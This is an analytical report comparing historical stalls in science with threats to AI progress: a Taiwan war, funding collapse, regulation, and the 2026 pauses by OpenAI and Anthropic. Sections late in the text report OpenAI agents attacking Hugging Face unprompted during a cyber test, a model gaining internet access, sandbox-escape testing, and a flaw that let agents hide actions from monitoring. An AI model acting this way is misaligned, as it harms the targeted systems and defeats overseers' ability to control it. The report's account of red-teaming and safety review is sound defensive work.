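Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says a forgotten 1950s European alliance secretly secured Taiwan’s chip*. Taiwanese companies assemble about 90 per cent of servers, according to an opinion column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo on why Taiwan matters to the United States. David Feith, a former official on the US National Security Council, said in June 2026 that nobody could replace Taiwan in the AI supply chain for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

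Losing existing AI chips would matter much less than losing the factories that make them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means that each year the factories add more than twice the capacity that existed at the start of the year. If a war destroyed nine-tenths of all AI chips but no factories, the factories could replace them in about five months.

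Suppose the war destroys the factories in Taiwan but no chips elsewhere, and the rest of the world can make only a tenth of the present yearly output. After three years, the world's AI computing capacity would be about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 36 times without the war. Losing Taiwan would therefore stall the growth of compute but not reverse it, unless fighting also reached the data centres or the chips wore out before anyone could replace them.

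Construction times give a rough idea of how long the stall would last. The memory factories begun in response to the current shortage should open by 2028, and a new 13-billion-dollar SK Hynix plant will not start operating until 2030. Even in peacetime, with engineers and equipment available, a factory takes several years to build. Taiwan's chip industry took far longer. From the 1970s, its government founded a research institute, bought licences for American technology, opened a science park at Hsinchu and paid to train engineers.

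Other countries could build on existing capacity to replace Taiwan's output. Samsung already makes advanced processors for large American AI companies, and Taiwanese companies are building factories in the United States, although Feith warns that permit problems may limit them. A reasonable guess is that the first replacement factories would open after three to five years and that restoring Taiwan's full output would take a decade or more.

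That is short compared with the recovery from the loss of Kaifeng. Private ironmasters fully replaced the lost state output only under the Qing, more than five centuries after the Jurchens took the city. But the northern ironworks seem to have suffered more from losing their best customers than from losing furnaces. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the customers would still be there and would pay very high prices for chips, as they do for memory. A war that also ruined the American or Chinese economy would be much more like the fall of Kaifeng, because there might be nobody with the money to rebuild.

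### Knowledge that a war would leave behind

Most knowledge about AI would survive such a war. Thousands of computers around the world hold copies of the same papers, programs and open models, and a digital copy is as good as the original. People carry the knowledge too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 took their first degree in China, and that frequent job changes spread what they know between companies and countries. China lost its clockmaking knowledge after the Song dynasty, but an AI method that companies on several continents use is much less likely to disappear.

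Chip-making is more vulnerable, because much of what its engineers know isn't written down. Taiwan bought American licences in the 1970s but still had to train people for years before it could compete. If the factories closed for a decade, many engineers would retire or change careers, and their successors would have to relearn part of the work by trial and error.

After a war over Taiwan, people might know how to train better AI but lack the chips. Similarly, Egyptian farmers still knew how to dig canals after the Black Death, but too few of them were left to do it. AI companies would be better off in one respect, because idle chips do not deteriorate as quickly as canals that fill with silt every year. They could keep running their existing models and use them to look for ways to save compute, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, each saving would be worth less than when the supply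 of chips was growing.

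## Patrons of early science and the funding of AI research

AI research could also stall in peacetime, with every chip factory running, if its funders withdrew their money. Most scientists before about 1700 faced the same risk. They could earn a modest living by teaching, but an observatory or a library of translations required patronage from a ruler, official or rich family, who could withdraw it at any time.

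### Caliphs, secretaries and emperors

Baghdad had an unusually large number of patrons, who from about 750 to 1000 paid for Arabic translations of nearly all the Greek books on science and philosophy they could find. Gutas, in *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture*, sorts these patrons into caliphs and their families, courtiers, state and military officials, and scholars. The caliph al-Mansur, who founded the city, used astrology to support his dynasty's claim to rule, and astrologers needed astronomy and mathematics. The secretaries who ran the empire had to learn accounting, surveying and timekeeping. Some commissions were more personal, such as the book on eight-month embryos that a concubine of the caliph al-Mutawakkil ordered from Hunayn ibn Ishaq, the most celebrated translator.

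Translators were scarce and expensive. In *Financial Power and the Thirst for Knowledge*, Mdallel counts 22 patrons but at most 19 translators for the works of the Greek physician Galen. A tenth-century writer reported that the Banu Musa, three rich brothers, paid 500 gold dinars a month for a translator, which Mdallel converts to about 132,000 dollars at the gold price of July 2022. That seems too high for one man, since an oil merchant who became vizier, and whose spending impressed the chroniclers, paid 2,000 dinars a month for all his translators and scribes together.

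The Banu Musa were themselves astronomers, mathematicians and engineers, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *Scientific Translators and Powerful Patrons*, so they could judge the work they paid for.

In Song China, the state was the main patron of astronomy, which it needed for the calendar and divination. The state could check a calendar against the sky or against a neighbour's. In 1077 the official Su Song visited the Khitans in the north and had to tell the emperor that their calendar was slightly better than his. The emperor's astronomers received fines and other punishments.

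Nine years later, the government ordered a new astronomical clock and an inspection of its instruments, according to the encyclopedia entry *Su Song*. Su Song's clock was a water-driven wooden tower about 12 metres high. It reproduced the movements of the Sun, Moon and stars, and its figurines announced the hours, according to the University of Oxford's *Astronomical Clock of Su Song (1020-1101)*. In a single century the Song also cast five armillary spheres, sets of nested rings for measuring the positions of stars. Each used more than ten tonnes of copper, according to the Asian Art Museum's *Science in the Tang (618-906) and Song (960-1279) Dynasties*, so few private patrons could have afforded one.

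### Why rival patrons paid better

European patrons in the sixteenth century usually understood less of their scholars' work than the Banu Musa did. David (2001), in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, argues that the patrons' ignorance helped create open science, in which researchers publish their findings quickly and let others check them.

Medieval scholars and craftsmen had mostly kept their discoveries secret. A patron who wanted a practical discovery, such as a better way to aim a cannon, often had reason to keep it secret too. But nobles also supported scholars for prestige, which David calls the "ornamental" motive, and a discovery brings no prestige until other people hear about it. Prestige is also relative, so nobles wanted scholars more famous than those at rival courts.

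During the sixteenth century, astronomers and engineers began to use mathematics that few nobles could follow. A duke could see whether he liked a portrait, but he could not tell a good mathematician from a fraud, and he risked embarrassment if he hired the wrong one. Patrons therefore came to rely on the opinions of other mathematicians, who gave them evidence of who was skilled by writing to one another about new results, setting public problems and holding contests.

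Competition between courts also improved scholars' terms. Suppose employing a famous astronomer is worth 100 gold coins a year to a duke, and the astronomer could earn 30 by teaching. A single duke can hire him for a little over 30. Two rival dukes will bid against each other until his pay nears 100, because a discovery that glorifies one court does nothing for the other. If the dukes want a better pump instead, each would rather let the other pay for it and then copy the design, so the inventor may get very little. In practice, one patron seldom paid enough to live on securely, so scholars looked for several, which gave them another reason to make themselves widely known.

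Galileo's career fits much of this. He earned 1,600 lire a year as a professor at Padua until 1606, but in 1604 he also took in about 7,500 lire from twenty lodgers and 2,600 from private lessons, according to Biagioli's *Galileo's Instruments of Credit*. He sold instruments too, but every extra customer wanted lessons, and he was running out of time to teach. In March 1610 he announced that he had found moons circling Jupiter and named them after the Medici, who ruled Tuscany. By July he was philosopher and mathematician to the grand duke, with a generous salary and few duties. He stopped selling instruments and gave telescopes to princes and cardinals. According to David, he also urged the grand duke to send telescopes to other rulers so they could admire the "Medicean stars" for themselves.

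In an earlier book, *Galileo, Courtier*, Biagioli argues that life at court shaped the questions Galileo studied, his methods and even his conclusions. The claim about his questions is easier to accept than the claim about his conclusions, since astronomers who were not paid by the Medici could see the same moons of Jupiter.

Galileo is a less convincing example of openness. He published what he saw through the telescope but did not explain how to make one, because he wanted a monopoly on the discoveries. His desire for prestige gave him a reason to announce his results but not to share his methods. AI companies now do something similar. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts advertised a model it had not released.

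David's own figures also weaken the role he gives to mathematics. Europeans founded about 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century, and most of these had interests much broader than science. If scholars in other fields were already forming societies, scientists may have copied them without the special reason David proposes. His explanation of why rivalry raised pay does not depend on this point.

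### When a patron died or changed his mind

Royal favour could end suddenly. The philosopher Ahmad al-Sarakhsi tutored a grandson of al-Mutawakkil, and when his pupil became caliph in 892, al-Sarakhsi joined his circle of companions. Within a few years he fell into disgrace and was executed. Later writers blamed his lack of piety. Gutas thinks he lost a court intrigue against the vizier's son and a Turkish general, probably because he favoured other candidates for vizier.

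Galileo had two powerful supporters, Cardinal Maffeo Barberini and the grand duke of Tuscany. Barberini wrote a poem in his honour in 1620 and became Pope Urban VIII three years later, but he turned against Galileo over the *Dialogue*, and the trial followed. The grand duke could not prevent the trial, but he kept Galileo in his post. When Galileo died in 1642, the duke appointed Torricelli as his mathematician, and the discovery of atmospheric pressure came the next year. The duke's support preserved the position, though it could not restore Galileo's freedom to write about the Earth's motion.

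The Florentine academy that studied air pressure and heat depended on the grand duke's brother, Prince Leopoldo. It stopped meeting in 1667, the year he became a cardinal, although several leading members left Florence at about the same time. The Royal Society in London, founded in 1660, and the Académie des Sciences in Paris, founded in 1666, had a more durable arrangement. They had royal backing, but their existence did not depend on any one scholar's friendship with a ruler. By 1793, another 70 official societies had been founded on the same model.

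### Whether patronage failed first

If a loss of patrons had ended the three earlier bursts, funding should have fallen before science declined, but this did not happen in Baghdad. The caliphs began to lose power to their Turkish troops after the 830s, and the soldiers killed Caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861. Caliphs then gave less support to translation, but it peaked in the following century because other patrons kept paying for it.

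In Gutas's view, translation slowed around 1000 because Arabic science had overtaken the Greek books. By then, patrons were commissioning original work. The caliphate's break-up even created more patrons, as provincial rulers tried to match Baghdad's culture. Al-Biruni and Avicenna, a philosopher and physician, worked in Central Asia, and Ibn al-Haytham worked in Cairo.

This supports David's argument that rival courts help scholars. But rivalry only makes patrons spend, and they can compete in areas other than science. Rulers also gained prestige by founding madrasas, whose endowments supported lawyers. A shortage of official jobs may have worsened the decline in science but cannot have started it, because secular officials were still becoming more common in Chaney's data when the decline began. More likely, patrons changed what they funded while they still had plenty of money.

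In China, the patron of Su Song's astronomical clock, the Northern Song court, fell suddenly. The Jurchen army dismantled the clock in 1127, and later attempts to reassemble it failed, according to the Chinese Text Project. Su Song's treatise on the clock, printed in 1094, survived, so people had the pieces and a description but evidently lacked some of the builders' skill. By 1127, on Broadberry's estimates, Chinese incomes had already lost their early Song gains, so the court outlasted the economy's best years.

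The Medici did so too. They paid for experiments in the 1650s and 1660s, long after Florence had lost much of its cloth trade.

### Who pays for AI research

Most of the money for AI research comes from a few very large technology companies and from investors in the firms that make the leading models. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were planning about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times tally reported by Tom's Hardware. In July Amazon raised its plan to about 220 billion dollars, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to between 195 and 205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Much of this money goes on chips and data centres, although Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

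OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. News reports usually give the companies' "annualised" revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sherwood News reported the first two figures below, which came from OpenAI's finance chief. The others come from The Business Times, Axios and Reuters.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue (billion dollars) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
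| OpenAI | 2024 | 6 | Company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over 20 | Company |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Over 40 | The Business Times |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Nearly 70 | Axios, unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over 65 | Reuters, one unnamed source |

A rise from 40 to 70 billion in seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two reports may measure different things, so the lower figure is safer to use.

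These companies also spend heavily. In September 2025 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI expected to spend about 115 billion dollars more than it took in by the end of 2029. Two months later the Wall Street Journal reported, from company documents, that Anthropic expected to break even in 2028. Both forecasts are now old, and revenue and spending have grown a great deal since.

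Investors cover the difference. On 29 September 2026 Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion, up from 852 billion in March. The new valuation would be 20 times OpenAI's annualised revenue if Axios is right, and about 35 times if the August figure is closer. In August The Business Times described the company as heading for a share listing, which would let the public invest too.

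### How easily the money could stop

Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, argues that AI investment has become unstable. Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, and these rely on the same few cloud companies and chip suppliers. Investors often value AI companies for their expected future leadership, which makes it hard to tell lasting progress from speculation. Kebande gives no financial figures, so the essay does not show how large this danger is.

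If equipment lasts five years, the 725 billion dollars of purchases in 2026 will cost roughly 145 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about 135 billion a year, if the highest reports are right. But companies that bought as much every year would, by the fifth year, have to recover the full 725 billion annually, before paying for electricity and staff. AI model companies don't have to cover the whole bill, because the four big spenders also use the equipment for search, advertising and other customers. Still, AI model companies or others would need several times today's revenue.

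AI's funders are also financially tied to one another. In September 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it intended to invest up to 100 billion dollars in OpenAI, which planned to buy millions of its chips. A supplier that funds its customers loses both its investment and its sales if they fail. When a Renaissance prince ran out of money, another court could hire his astronomer, but AI's backers might all withdraw in the same month because they watch the same results and share prices.

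However, even the more cautious figure for OpenAI's revenue is almost seven times its 2024 revenue. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon make large profits from older businesses and could cover AI losses for years. Kebande also notes that governments increasingly treat advanced models and chip-making as strategic assets, so some states would probably pay for research that private investors abandoned.

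David's theory suggests another reason for AI funding to continue. An AI company values its model partly for being better than its rivals' models, just as a duke valued his astronomer partly for being better than other dukes' astronomers. So no company wants to be the first to cut spending, even if returns are poor. But once companies began cutting back, the same rivalry could speed up the retreat, since each would need to spend less to stay ahead of the others.

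AI research would still have growing resources for a while after a large cut. If the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, it would more than double in the first year after purchases halved, and grow by about 53 per cent in the second if purchases stayed at the lower level. Slower growth in compute, not an immediate shortage, would therefore cause the slowdown.

### What earlier busts left behind

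AI has lost much of its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its supporters had promised, and the council then funded it at only a few universities. The American military's research agency also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. In the 1980s companies bought special computers to run "expert systems", programs that applied rules gathered from specialists. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, and AI funding shrank again.

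The most important ideas survived both collapses. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its layers. Many researchers lost interest in neural networks during the 1990s, but a small group carried on, partly with Canadian public money. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained by backpropagation. They had made some improvements, but the biggest changes since 1986 were a huge set of labelled images and fast graphics chips. The lean years probably delayed the field less than they seem to have, because researchers would have had to wait for those chips anyway.

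Su Song's book about his clock survived, but nobody could use it well enough to rebuild the clock. Researchers never stopped working on neural networks, so nobody had to recover the skill from old papers.

Investment busts can also leave useful equipment behind. British investors overinvested in railways in the 1840s, and share prices more than halved after their 1845 peak. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. But the length of railway in use roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, and the trains kept running after investors lost their savings. In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies later bought unused fibre cheaply and used it to carry internet traffic.

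An AI bust would leave behind less equipment of lasting value than a railway or fibre bust. Rails and fibre last for decades, but if computing per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, as it has recently, chips would be worth little after five years because new ones would offer more than seven times as much computing for the same money. Data centre buildings and their power connections would keep more of their value, and trained models would survive too.

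The knowledge most at risk of being lost is what companies keep secret. David (2004), in *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions*, calls open science "a fragile cultural legacy of western Europe's history", and commercial funders have the same reason for secrecy as a prince with a better cannon, which is to keep an advantage over rivals. The leading AI companies publish few details of how they train their best models. If one of them failed, its staff would take much of that knowledge to other firms, and a buyer would get its files. But if every company stopped large training runs for ten years, the skill of doing them could fade, as chip engineers' skills would if their factories closed for a long time. A researcher in the 1990s could keep practising on a small neural network with an ordinary computer, but nobody could practise that way on a training run that costs hundreds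 of millions of dollars.

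## Whether governments or dominant firms could stop AI progress

People with enough power can end a research boom even while money and chips are still plentiful. On Chaney's account, religious scholars did this to Islamic science, and Venice's hereditary council shut newcomers out of the best trade. Stopping AI research would take both motive and power, and the candidates today are the leading AI companies, regulators, the occupations that AI threatens, and the American and Chinese governments.

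### Mokyr's conditions and the places research can go

Mokyr set out four conditions for innovation in the March 2026 speech that CEIBS summarised:

- People must gain from pursuing unusual ideas, not suffer for it.
- The market for ideas must be open, with no buyer or seller too powerful.
- Scientists must be free to move to wherever they work best.
- Governments must control neither too much nor too little.

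Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750, and according to the CEIBS account, much of the world still broadly does. Mokyr named economic nationalism, populism, xenophobia and misinformation as forces that could undermine them. Tariffs and sanctions slow the exchange of ideas, populists teach voters to distrust experts, and hostility to immigrants keeps inventors out. As an example of this hostility, he cites American restrictions on visas for skilled workers, which could hurt AI in particular because so many leading AI researchers earned their first degree in China.

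Mokyr doubts that one government could stop innovation. When Aventine asked him about American cuts to research funding, he said that the leading work would move to China, Europe or elsewhere, perhaps slowing a little on the way. He said this holds "as long as the world is not a single entity". This view fits his wish, reported in *Nobel Laureate Mokyr on AI, Innovation and the Uneasy Marriage of Tech* (Wang, 2025), that China should go as far and as fast as it can.

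AI research is harder to move than Galileo's manuscript was, because a researcher who leaves the United States still needs thousands of chips, and few countries have them. China is the obvious refuge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American research stopped, Chinese companies could therefore reach today's American level in about a year at their present pace. They might slow down after that, because they would no longer have better American models to copy through methods such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

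### Frey on why leading economies stagnate

In *How Progress Ends*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that exploring a new technology goes best when many people can try ideas independently, while spreading it widely takes bureaucracy, which can coordinate big projects. A country that does well at one stage therefore stagnates at the next if its institutions don't change.

Suppose an odd but good idea has a 10 per cent chance of convincing any given funder. In a country with twenty funders who decide independently, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting money, compared with 10 per cent if a single research ministry decides. But once people know the idea works, one ministry may build a national network faster than twenty funders could. The Soviet Union built steel mills quickly because engineers already knew how to, but it fell behind in computers, where nobody knew in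 advance which designs would work best.

According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *How Progress Ends*, Frey blames stagnation on rigid bureaucracies and corporate monopolies. He thinks the United States and China have both fallen short of expectations, and that neither can rely on AI for a great leap forward.

Some reviewers are unconvinced by Frey's theory. Jewell, in *Book Review*, would rather ask how progress changes direction than how it ends. *No guide for the future* (2025), a review from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, questions whether caution and rigidity are to blame, as Frey argues, and also questions his use of history. The theory is also hard to test, because the balance between the two kinds of organisation usually looks wrong only after growth has stopped. Song officials bought iron at fixed prices both during the boom and afterwards, so a historian could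 cite the same policy as good coordination or as bad bureaucracy.

### Whether a dominant company would want to stop

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, newsletter writer Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the most advanced AI and that others will struggle to catch up. Google may be an exception, since it released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, but a market with about three leaders is still very concentrated.

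In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a company earns 100 a year from its model, and a better one would earn 120 but cost 50 a year to develop. If the company has no rivals, the better model adds only 20 to its income, so it keeps the old one. A newcomer would gain the full 120. If a newcomer could build the better model, the first company has to build it too or lose its 100.

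Concentration alone is therefore unlikely to stop AI progress while the leaders can still overtake one another. A merger, a private agreement to slow down or a law that kept newcomers out would threaten progress more. So far the companies do seem to be competing. Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

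### Regulation and threatened trades

Workers whose jobs AI threatens have the same motive as the German ribbon makers, and some have won protection. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters got a contract that limits how studios can use AI to write scripts. In 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy without a licensed professional. Such rules restrict the use of AI in one trade or place but don't restrict research. If enough trades won such rules, research could slow indirectly, because AI companies would have fewer customers to pay for it.

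Mokyr expects ageing societies to run short of workers rather than jobs, which would weaken this kind of opposition. If he is wrong, the opposition could be much stronger than it has been so far.

Threatened companies have more money to lobby with. On 30 November the share prices of the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But software companies can use AI in their own products, so they may prefer buying it to blocking it.

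AI companies might also welcome regulation that hurts their smaller rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's proposals for a law, arguing that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. The blog jeremysbike (2026), in *How Progress Ends*, summarises Frey as similarly arguing that big established firms benefit from regulation. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the most advanced level, so a start-up could ignore them at first but would have to meet them just as it became a serious rival.

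### The American and Chinese governments

Governments have the most power to stop AI research, but at present the two that matter most, the United States and China, want to win the race. When Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This rivalry gives Beijing a reason to protect its AI companies even though it controls them tightly. By contrast, people who argue that a unified state held back invention in China say its rulers had no comparable rival to fear in the centuries after 1279.

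Both governments restrict research in other ways. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, an example of the economic nationalism Mokyr warns about. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The rule could steer researchers away from sensitive subjects, much as the Index did in Italy, but it puts little pressure on work in mathematics or chip design. Yang and Davis, writing for a group that campaigns for democracy in China, conclude from the work of Mokyr and his fellow laureates that societies fall behind when they suppress experiments or isolate themselves.

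### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Most of the people who slowed AI research in 2026 were doing that research themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, during a cybersecurity test in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

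Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed that companies first let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, which would need government support for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed to match the promise about evaluators.

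The companies' pauses were limited:

| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | The main training run (pretraining) for its next model | To protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour | Moved from November to January 2027 or later |
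| Anthropic | General release of its newest models | To get better at detecting misuse | On hold |
| Anthropic | Use of each new leading model to improve later ones | To give people time to study it | 14-day wait, on trial |

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified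 this.

Anthropic kept its smaller research projects going, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. This is closer to a change of direction than an end to research. Such changes can matter, as when Islamic scholars moved from astronomy to law. But Anthropic's staff are still studying AI, and what they learn may help improve it.

### A slowdown or a closure

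In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let officials block the training or use of models that failed safety standards. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

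The waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI research, efficiency could still rise 16-fold a year with the longer wait and 64-fold with the shorter one, far above the recent threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. So the rule would prevent runaway growth without causing a stall, unless officials kept extending the wait.

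OpenAI made a different proposal the same day. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety improved. They argued that people could lose control even of an AI with the right values if they could no longer understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also complained that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that the company could not tell whether its rivals followed similar standards.

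Altman and Brockman would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. With a perplexity of 10, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity depends on the text and on how the model divides it up, so it is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says that Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between companies and don't name anyone to check or enforce the limits. Amodei wants legally binding rules because he thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

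Scientists have paused dangerous research before and later resumed it. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules the following February, and by 1978 researchers were using the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. The pause had a clear purpose, and commercial competition was much weaker than it is in AI.

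But a temporary ban can also last. The Catholic Church suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 and published the corrections it wanted in 1620, yet it kept the book on its Index of banned books until 1835. A slowdown differs from this kind of closure in three ways: research on the dangers continues, people can know in advance what would end the slowdown, and someone other than whoever imposed it can challenge it. Amodei's proposals meet the first condition and partly meet the second. Anthropic's own delay doesn't meet the third, because only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough.

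Critics focus on that weakness. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original training date. The company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It released new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company calling for a slowdown is winning. These are good arguments for outside control but weaker ones against slowing down, since a company can profit from advice that is right.

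Others want more than Amodei does. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company determined to get round them. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, expected research to continue anyway. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's worry about models that help build their successors inside the company.

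### Whether coordination would close the refuge

Mokyr's remark about a single world authority points to a problem with Amodei's third step. If the United States and China slowed down together, researchers could not escape by moving from one to the other. Neither government is close to agreeing to this. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, and he does want to keep advanced chips out of China while asking for its cooperation. Axios reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These measures could prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't limit research.

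A treaty would be easier to enforce on AI than on books. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips, and most of the best ones come from Taiwan, so inspectors could track them from the factory. Small experiments would be much harder to find. To ban those too, inspectors would have to monitor individual researchers' work. That would be much closer to the closures of the past than a limit on training runs would be.

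The rules for leaving a treaty may matter more than its existence. Suppose that in any given decade each of the two governments has an even chance of wanting to stop advanced AI research, that they decide independently, and that no other country can do the work. In the long run, both would be closed for this share of the time:

| Arrangement | Decades closed |
|---|---|
| No treaty | 25% |
| Treaty that either government can leave | 25% |
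| Treaty that lasts until both agree to end it | 50% |

In the last case, the two governments have a one in four chance of both wanting to sign the treaty in any decade, and once they have signed, a one in four chance per decade of both wanting to end it. Research would be closed as often as under a single world government. If the treaty lapsed unless both governments renewed it, research would be closed only 25 per cent of the time, and they could still slow down together when both saw a danger.
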